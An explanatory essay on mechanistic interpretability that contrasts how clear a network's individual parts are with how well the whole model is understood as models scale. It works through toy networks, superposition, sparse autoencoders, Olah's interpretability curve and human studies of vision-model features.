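# Understanding the parts of a neural network and understanding the whole as models grow more capable

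## Background: neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers, and the finished program may translate, write code or recognise a dog in a photograph without anyone knowing in detail how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe its usual plan, which is to break the network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, learn what each one does and how they interact, and reason from there to the behaviour of the entire network.

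A researcher could know what each component responds to and still not know how millions of them produce an answer together. As models grow, each component could become easier to describe while the number of components, and of ways they combine, keeps rising. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### One sentence through a small network

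A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It splits "The dog chased the" into four tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. Real models use lists thousands of numbers long, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, so in this example the list for the final "the" is (0, 1).

That list is the start of a running total, called the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to an information highway that each layer reads from and adds to without erasing what was there. In a transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In the example, it brings information about "dog" and "chased" to the final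 "the" by adding (2, 0), so the stream becomes (2, 1). The MLP block, also called the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time and contains the neurons.

Suppose the small network has a single neuron. It multiplies the numbers in the stream by its input weights, say 1 and −0.5, and adds the results: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. It then applies an activation function to the sum. The simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so 1.5 stays as it is. This number is the neuron's activation on this token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the list is (0, 2), the neuron adds (0, 3) and the stream becomes (2, 4).

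The input weights, the fixed output list and the corresponding numbers in the attention block are all weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the text, whereas activations change with every token.

At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary. In this example the vocabulary has three tokens. The score for "cat" is the second number in the stream, the score for "ball" is the first, and the score for "moon" is always 0, so the scores are 4, 2 and 0. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. This gives "cat" about 87 percent, "ball" 12 percent and "moon" less than 2 percent.

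Loss measures how far off such predictions are. If the text continues with "cat", the loss is −ln(0.87), or 0.14; a model certain of "cat" would score 0. Training computes the loss over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Researchers also use loss to test how much a part matters. They switch the part off, which they call ablation, and measure how the loss changes. When the small network's neuron is switched off, the stream stays at (2, 1), the probability of "cat" drops to 24 percent and the loss rises to 1.41.

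In most recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums from the stream instead of one. It passes the first through an activation function, so that it works as a gate, and multiplies the result by the second. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a unit of this kind in the middle of an MLP block, with a single number as its output. Because of the multiplication, that number can be strongly negative. If the neuron in the example had an activation of −1.5, it would add (0, −3) and push "cat" down instead of up. The texts that produce negative activations might also be quite different from those that produce positive ones. *GLUScope* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, sorts example texts by all four combinations of signs in the two sums. A coarser count uses only the sign of the final activation and gives each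 neuron a positive and a negative pole.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a line curving to the left, the text being in Korean, or the speaker being sarcastic. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of neuron activations, such as neuron A going up by one while neuron B goes down by a half. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented this as the first of three "speculative claims" about neural networks and treated single neurons as the simplest kind of direction.

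The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and did not firmly commit to any. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, and deliberately do not require that humans be able to name them. Under this definition, a network could consist entirely of features and still contain many that mean nothing to the people studying it.

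Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cars because its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. Circuits in language models can also include attention. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An attention unit in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Sally" is marked as coming after "Aunt". A unit in a later layer matches the new "Aunt" to that mark and copies "Sally" as the prediction.

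A claim about a circuit can be tested. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. But a claim about a small circuit covers far less than a claim about how the model behaves.

### Neurons with several meanings

The same InceptionV1 network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bricken and colleagues describe a small language model with a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like these, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called polysemantic. They make circuits much harder to read. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

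The best-known explanation for why training would produce such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. The model that Elhage and colleagues used to study it is small enough to work through by hand. For example, two neurons, A and B, can store three features: the text is about cooking, football or tax. Each feature has its own pair of activations, spaced evenly like three spokes of a wheel: cooking is (1, 0), football is (−0.5, 0.87) and tax is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, their pairs add up. To read out a feature, the model multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

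| Text is about | Neuron A | Neuron B | Cooking, read out | Football, read out | Tax, read out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one topic is present, the read-out is perfect, even though two neurons represent three features. For example, on cooking text the football read-out is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero. But neither neuron has a clear meaning of its own, because neuron A changes with all three topics, and neuron B goes up for football and down for tax.

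The read-out becomes less accurate when topics coincide. In a text about both cooking and football, each topic reads at half strength, and when all three topics are present they cancel to nothing. These errors are less frequent when the features are rare. If each topic appears independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more coincide in about three texts out of ten thousand, so the network gains a third feature with very few errors. If each appeared in half of all texts, the read-out would fail half the time. Larger networks can fit far more features this way. A space with *n* neurons holds only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

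Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case of polysemanticity without superposition. In their example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on for one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

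Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how researchers measure it. A neuron that activates for both "lender" and "riverside" looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ask how far such overlaps reflect a shared word, in this case "bank". Cammarata, a coauthor of *Zoom In*, has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was a misdiagnosis from the start.

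### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need a way to recover the features. The sparse autoencoder became the standard tool for this. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, without changing the first network's weights.

They begin by running a large amount of text through the language model and recording the activations at one place in it, for example the neurons of one layer. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns each recorded list into a much longer one with a number for every entry in a "dictionary" of candidate features. Its second half, the decoder, holds a direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by that entry's number and adds everything up, in an attempt to rebuild the original activations. Training then minimises two things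 at once, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and a is the list of dictionary numbers. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second adds up the sizes of the dictionary numbers, so it penalises explanations that use many entries, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

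The two neurons above show why the penalty is needed. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three correct directions and receives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). "Football at 1, nothing else" rebuilds them exactly. So does "cooking at 0.5, football at 1.5, tax at 0.5", because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The dictionary numbers add up to 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty steers training toward the first, which in this case is also the true one. The penalty also pulls football's number slightly below 1, so even a well-trained autoencoder rebuilds the activations with a small error. Once training ends, people or other AI models read the texts that most strongly activate each entry and give it a label.

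Bricken and colleagues turned to this method after trying to train language models without superposition. They abandoned that approach because neurons stayed polysemantic even without superposition, for the reason the on-off neuron illustrates. They also decided against more powerful methods of finding a dictionary, partly because they worried that these could recover features the language model itself cannot access. Researchers were also moving away from neurons for other reasons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recall that the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and that single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

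A dictionary describes a reconstruction of the model, and the description may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computes. Zhang and colleagues warn that small reconstruction errors can accumulate until the reconstruction behaves differently from the original model. Some dictionary entries never activate, and researchers usually have to train a new autoencoder for each layer. Tigges and colleagues prefer to study neurons directly rather than through what they call a "learned proxy". Published papers therefore variously treat neurons, poles or dictionary entries as the parts of a model.

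### Mixture-of-experts models

In the networks described so far, which researchers call dense, every neuron runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons of a layer into groups, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A small set of weights called the router reads the residual stream at that token and gives each expert a score. The few experts with the highest scores run, and the model adds their outputs to the stream, usually in proportion to the scores. The other experts don't run for that token, but may run for the next one. With eight experts of 100 neurons each and a router that selects two, a layer has 800 neurons and uses 200 for each token. Some models add a shared expert that runs on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) discusses one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

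A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total number of weights and the number it uses on any one token. The Qwen model's name includes both, about 35 billion in total and roughly 3 billion in use per token. A comparison with a dense model can come out differently depending on which figure it uses. Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model also has a router that chooses between experts, and any full account of the model must explain those choices.

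### Scale and capability

A model's scale is how many weights it has, how much text it was trained on and how much computation the training used. Its capability is what it can do. Scale and capability have mostly risen together, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of language models mainly to larger models, more data and more computing power.

A model can also become more capable without growing. If further training changed the fixed output list of the neuron in "The dog chased the" from (0, 2) to (0, 3), the probability of "cat" would rise from 87 to 97 percent and the loss would fall from 0.14 to 0.03, with the same single neuron. Developers routinely improve models without adding parts, by training them for longer, choosing better text, or adding a later round of training on mathematics and programming problems. A large model with poor training can be weaker than a smaller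 one with good training. Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it averages over all kinds of text and a small change in the average may hide a large change in a particular skill.

Most studies of how interpretability changes as models grow compare models of different sizes, often from the same family. If neurons are easier to interpret in the larger models, that is direct evidence about the effect of size but only indirect evidence about the effect of capability. Comparing models of the same size but different abilities, such as early and late checkpoints of one model, would give better evidence about capability.

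## Two questions inside "is this model interpretable?"

If researchers found that a typical neuron is easier to explain in a large language model than in a small one, they might reasonably call the large model more interpretable. But that finding may not help someone who wants to know whether the model could ever help a user build a weapon. That person might just as reasonably call the large model less interpretable, because it contains so much more to check. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it refers to several distinct ideas.

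### Clear parts and an understood whole

Part-level clarity is how well people or tools can say what a typical single part of a model does. To measure it, researchers choose a kind of part, such as neurons or dictionary entries, and give each part in a sample a score. The score could be, for example, how well a written description of a neuron predicts its activations on new text. The model's part-level clarity is the average:

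clarity = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the score of the first part in the sample, and n is the number of parts sampled. Because this is an average, it doesn't depend on how many parts the model has. A network with a thousand neurons and a network with a billion can both score 0.7. A plain average also weights every part equally, so a neuron that hardly affects the output counts as much as one that often determines it.

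Whole-model understanding is an account of how a model's parts together produce its behaviour, good enough to predict or rule out what the model will do. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) ask for similar "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. They distinguish these from "global" explanations, which provide some information about a model as a whole. For instance, a chart of how a model's house-price estimates change on average with floor area is a global explanation, but someone could draw it without knowing anything about how the model arrives at its estimates.

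Lipton similarly distinguished decomposability from simulatability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be decomposable because each question can be put in plain words, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time.

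Either property can occur without the other. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if a model has a very large number of rules, nobody can work out its decision in their head, however simple each rule is. Conversely, anyone can use pen and paper to work through the two-neuron network that stores cooking, football and tax, although neither neuron has a clear meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, but this network is a counterexample, at least if its neurons are the parts.

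A large model can also need little work for each prediction. Lipton noted that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the time needed to make a prediction with it. A full binary tree with 20 levels of questions contains more than a million of them, but each patient's prediction uses only 20. A doctor could follow one patient's path in a few minutes and still not know what the tree predicts for most other patients. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

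Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition keep disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Large language models are far outside that range. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses roughly 3 billion weights on each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 95 years to compute a single token. Even then, they would know the output for one input but not why the model produced it.

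The meaning of one part can also depend on the rest of the model, even when that part is easy to read. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Vulnerable people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so without those inputs vaccination can appear to raise the risk of flu.

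### Five things "understanding the whole" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone understands large neural networks often have different achievements in mind.

One question is whether we know the model's architecture and weights. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that experts do know how these systems work, because people designed and built them. Experts know a network's structure, what it is for, and which mathematical function training asks it to approximate. Guest and her coauthors consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to call networks black boxes, and think that doing so helps sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

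A developer can look up any weight in a model and run the model to find its output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this but still hold that nobody understands the system. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the algorithm's physical implementation. Someone could know that a chess program's goal is to win, and know every instruction its processor executes, without knowing whether the program looks two moves ahead or ten. In a neural network, people choose the goal and the basic calculations, but training finds the algorithm.

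Much of this dispute is about the word "understand". Scale makes little difference to understanding in Guest and colleagues' sense, because developers know the weights of a trillion-weight model as exactly as those of a tiny one. Any understanding that declines as models grow must be of another kind.

A second possible achievement is labelling every part. Chris Olah's *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, gives an example that shows why labels are not enough. Suppose a network has "female", "nurse" and "doctor" neurons. If the "female" neuron excites "nurse" and inhibits "doctor", an auditor would probably conclude that the network is biased. If both weights were zero, this circuit would not have that bias, but the three labels could be the same.

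For this reason, Olah set a higher standard for fully reverse engineering a network. Researchers would need a theory of what every neuron does, and they would have to check that the theories fit together. For each neuron, they would take the theories about the previous layer as given and show that the weights produce that neuron as described. As another test, he suggested writing the weights by hand from the theory alone. Olah warned that making individual operations easier to reason about doesn't necessarily make the overall model easier to understand, since most of the complexity comes from composing repeated structures.

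People might also mean that they can predict what a model will do. They can often do this without looking inside it, as regular users of a chatbot learn what it is good at. But predictions based on a model's past behavior are least reliable in new situations. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Researchers found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. The mistake was easy to explain and predict once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, so in this case knowing about a few parts was enough to predict something important about the whole.

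People can understand a system without being able to predict it. Guest and colleagues point out that everything from pendulums to databases behaves in ways that people can't predict or control. Physicists understand the short equations for a pendulum with a joint in the middle, yet a tiny difference in how the pendulum starts can completely change where it is a minute later.

People may also want a short and faithful account, such as those equations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. With one equation and a starting position, anyone can reproduce an endless table of an ordinary pendulum's positions. They add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

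They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. "It adds the units and carries the one" would predict all of those answers but would be wrong about how the model gets them. Asking the model for 100 + 100 would reveal the error. In the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, proposed a looser working definition, that an interpretable network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so a replacement that passed this test could still mislead people about the original's failures.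 A faithful account may also be long. Olah thought that a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel.

Ruling behaviour out is the hardest achievement, because it means showing that a model will not do something on any input of a certain kind. In the network that completed "The dog chased the", the neuron adds twice its activation to the score for "cat", and ReLU keeps the activation from going below zero. So we know without testing that this neuron can't lower the score for "cat" on any text. But to show that nothing in the network ever lowers the score, a researcher would need to know the same about every other part that adds to the residual stream.

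Testing can't replace such knowledge. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. If a model handles a billion of them without failing, there is good reason to expect it to handle the next similar text, but much less reason to trust it with kinds of text the tests left out, or with a user who is searching for inputs that make it fail.

Whole-model understanding, as defined above, requires a faithful account that someone can use to predict or rule out behaviour in new situations. A person could know every weight, label every part and guess the model's usual answers well without having such an account.

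### Two imaginary networks

The average part of a network can become clearer while the work of understanding the whole grows. Suppose network A has 1,000 parts, half of them clear, and network B has 1,000,000 parts, 90 percent of them clear. Since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, A has about 500,000 pairs and B has about 500 billion.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
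| Share of parts that are clear | 50% | 90% |
| Unclear parts | 500 | 100,000 |
| Possible pairs of parts | about 500,000 | about 500 billion |
| Pairs with at least one unclear part | about 375,000 | about 95 billion |

On average, B's individual parts are much more interpretable than A's. But the average doesn't show that B has 200 times as many unclear parts and about a million times as many possible pairs of parts. A researcher who examined one pair a minute without stopping would finish A in just under a year and B in about 950,000 years.

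These counts exaggerate the problem in some ways. Most pairs of parts in a real network probably interact very little, and B's unclear parts might be unimportant. B can presumably also do much more than A, so having more unclear parts doesn't by itself mean that a larger share of its behaviour is unexplained.

The share depends on how many parts each behaviour involves. Suppose clear parts are scattered at random. If a typical behaviour in A involves three parts, all three are clear in 0.5³ of cases, or 12.5 percent. If a typical behaviour in B also involves three parts, all three are clear in 0.9³ of cases, or 73 percent, and B is far easier to understand in this respect. But if a typical behaviour in B involves 30 parts, all are clear in only 0.9³⁰ of cases, about 4 percent. The two networks are about equal when B uses 20 parts. Only experiments can settle whether larger models involve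 more parts in each behaviour.

### Olah's curve

The best-known picture of how interpretability might change with capability is a curve that Olah drew and Hubinger described in a 2019 post, which Olah called a pretty accurate account of his views. The curve starts with simple models that are easy to understand, such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations, while still stronger models can express the proper concepts and are easier to understand again. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image-recognition network.

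Olah expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, he expected it to fall as models used concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien. When a commenter asked where the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero belonged, Olah said he could only speculate. He expected the alien concepts to take more and more effort to understand, but to be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them. Hubinger suggested that interpretability might not fall at all if an "amplified overseer" interpreted the models instead of an unaided human.

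The curve plots interpretability on the vertical axis against model strength on the horizontal axis, but the explanation of its shape is almost entirely about concepts. From the dip onwards, the vertical axis therefore measures something close to how clear a model's individual parts are. At the left end, it could equally well measure understanding of the whole model, because a small linear regression has clear coefficients and few enough of them for a person to consider together. The explanation doesn't cover how many concepts a model has or how it combines them, so a high point at human level would not mean that people will understand human-level systems as wholes.

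Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, added that a network may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand their own concepts, he noted, but neuroscientists have trouble recovering them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain.

Olah has asked people not to take the curve too seriously. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later post about the dip, he said he made the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". He did think that some models become harder to understand and then easier, and he listed the image models he had in mind. Three entries refer to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and one of these also covers CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs.

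| Model | Olah's impression |
|---|---|
| MNIST model with no hidden layer | Easy to understand |
| MNIST model with one hidden layer | Very hard to understand |
| Large convolutional models for MNIST or CIFAR | Perhaps slightly easier |
| AlexNet | Noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few understandable neurons |
| InceptionV1 | Noticeably more interpretable still |

Olah described these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic. They also seem to mix the two questions. The model with no hidden layer is easy to understand as a whole because it has one set of weights for each digit, and a person can view each set as a picture. AlexNet ranks high because many of its individual neurons make sense, though it is not easy to understand as a whole.

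He offered several explanations for the pattern besides confused concepts. Weaker models might overfit, learning accidental details of their training examples, which could make their features harder to interpret. The stronger models might happen to have less superposition. The pattern might also be specific to vision, or even to the models he had studied. He suspected a mixture of causes. For language models, he thought superposition was the main one, because their features seem to be much rarer than those in vision models.

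Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the dip exists in language models. He said one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images". The post's author replied that the curve also starts high, so it could still fit language models if the small ones came before the dip and today's larger ones were still in it. Nanda answered that tiny image models had proved really hard to interpret and tiny transformers fairly easy, so the two kinds of model probably need different curves. One commenter guessed that separate symbols, such as words, suit clean algorithms, whereas an image model must use many of its weights to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

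Nanda's observation may also be about understanding the whole model rather than its individual parts. A one-layer transformer could be easier to interpret mainly because it is so small, even if large models have clearer neurons. If so, the observation is an objection to the curve as a picture of whole-model understanding, and it leaves open what happens to the clarity of individual parts.

Another commenter suggested changing the vertical axis to the total amount of capability that people can interpret. Researchers can explain nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it doesn't do much. Suppose a small model has ten abilities and people understand nine, while a large one has a thousand and people understand a hundred. The amount people understand has grown more than tenfold, but the share has fallen from 90 percent to 10. The commenter thought the share might approach zero even as the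 amount rose, and another replied that perhaps the share only fails to increase. Neither had measurements, but the suggestion explains how interpretability research could make steady progress while people understand a shrinking share of what models can do.

### An argument in four premises

The worry that clearer parts could accompany a less understandable whole can be laid out as an argument:

1. As models scale up, their typical parts become clearer.
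2. The number of parts, and of interactions between them, multiplies.
3. No short faithful account of the whole exists that would let someone skip most of those parts and interactions.
4. The capacity of whoever must understand the model does not keep pace.

Therefore, whole-model understanding falls as models scale up.

The conclusion is about the share of the model that someone can account for. Suppose a faithful account of one model takes 1,000 pages, and a team can master 500 of them. A much larger model takes a million pages, but by then the team has better tools and can master 50,000. The team can now master a hundred times as many pages, but the share of the model it can account for has dropped from half to a twentieth.

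Without premise 3, having more parts would not produce this result. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a short law relates its pressure to its temperature and volume. The law leaves out where each molecule is, which doesn't matter to someone inflating a tyre. If large models have comparable laws, and those laws cover the behaviour people care about, the number of neurons may hardly matter. In his 2023 note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah hoped for a more abstract account built on top of features and circuits, much as anatomy describes the body in terms of organs.

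Others doubt that any such story could be short enough. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further, arguing that expert systems, which followed rules written by people, already had the capabilities that such rules can capture. It concludes that because those capabilities proved insufficient, whatever makes language models more valuable must be what the rules leave out. This doesn't follow as it stands, because a model might use rules that people could read but had never managed to write. The argument depends most on premise 3, which remains an open question.

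Premise 4 is easiest to accept if a single unaided person must understand the model, because that person's abilities do not grow as models do. It is much less obvious for a large team, or for people working with AI systems that improve along with the models under study.

The conclusion does not need premise 1, because the other three premises would lead to it even if parts stayed equally clear or became less clear as models grew. Clearer parts would, if anything, help a little. If each part took half as long to explain but there were a thousand times as many, the work would grow 500-fold instead of a thousandfold. Premise 1 explains why the fall in understanding of the whole would be easy to miss. Researchers can estimate how clear the parts are from a few hundred neurons and watch the average rise from one model to the next, but it is much harder to measure how well anyone understands the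 whole.

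## Whether single parts become clearer as models grow

To test premise 1, researchers have to score parts from small and large models with the same method, because a change of method can look like an effect of size. Suppose one team scored a small model's neurons at 0.3 in 2023, and another scored a much larger model's neurons at 0.8 in 2026. The larger model may have clearer neurons, or the 2026 method might have given the small model 0.8 as well, in which case only the tools have improved. The best-known figures for language models have this problem. Researchers have varied size more deliberately in image models.

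### Image models of different sizes

The largest early experiment found no benefit from scale. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. They had two reasons to think scale might help. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise. Models with more neurons also have less need for superposition.

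More accurate image classifiers did not have clearer units in a study where more than 1,900 online crowd workers judged 767 single units, such as one channel of a convolutional network. For each unit, a worker saw some images that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. With real photographs as examples, workers were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, although the models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly below GoogLeNet. Scores fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit less extremely, so 80 percent overstates how well people understood a typical unit.

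Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test: people can often pick the right image by working out what a unit does not respond to. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32. The 2023 experiment had put ResNet-50 ahead, by 83 percent to 80. Compared with these new baselines, however, ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points higher and ResNet-50 only 23. The 2023 result still makes a large effect of scale unlikely, but with baselines that vary this much, it can't rule out a modest one. The nine models also differed in design, not just size, and the largest was only 13 times as big as the smallest.

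Colin and colleagues then built a different test and applied it to six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images without such labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. The parts they judged were dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's last layer. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three entries that contributed most to each model's classification, so their sample favours parts that affect the output.

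The judges were 377 people, who saw images that strongly activated a feature and heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The researchers called the score for this task localizability and scaled it so that a spot with average activation scores 50 and the most active spot scores 100. For example, if the photo's average activation is higher than the activation at 70 percent of its pixels, and someone clicks on a pixel that is more active than 85 percent of them, the click is halfway from average to best and scores 75.

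In the other task, people described the feature in their own words. The researchers used AI models to measure plausibility, which is how well each description fitted the images (chance is 0.19), and agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
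|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models are the same size as ViT-B and classify images better, yet people understood their features less well. The only comparison of sizes is between the two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B has roughly four times as many weights and did better on localizability, slightly better on agreement, and about the same on plausibility. This one comparison mildly supports premise 1.

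Across the six models, localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with classification accuracy. Neither this nor any other correlation with performance was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant under their test. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing a scene into labelled regions, so more capable models might even have less clear features. The results count against the idea that features automatically become clearer as models become more capable.

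Locality, meaning how tightly a feature's activation clusters in one area of an image, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 with localizability. Part of that correlation may arise because both measures come from the same heatmaps, but locality also had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement between people's descriptions. DINOv3's developers trained it to have local features, and it scored well above its predecessor DINOv2 on localizability. Models also tended to score higher if they grouped things into broad categories the way people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass.

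Colin and colleagues present their numbers as scores for whole models, but each number summarises judgments of single features from one layer, so it measures how clear individual parts are.

People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement, so feeling that you understand is a poor guide to whether you do. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A clarity score therefore needs a baseline, such as a chance level or a random network.

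### One network across a 300-fold range

Cammarata came closer to isolating the effect of size by retraining one network, InceptionV1. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He blames the network's architecture, which he thinks made its later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look even worse. He kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, he found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

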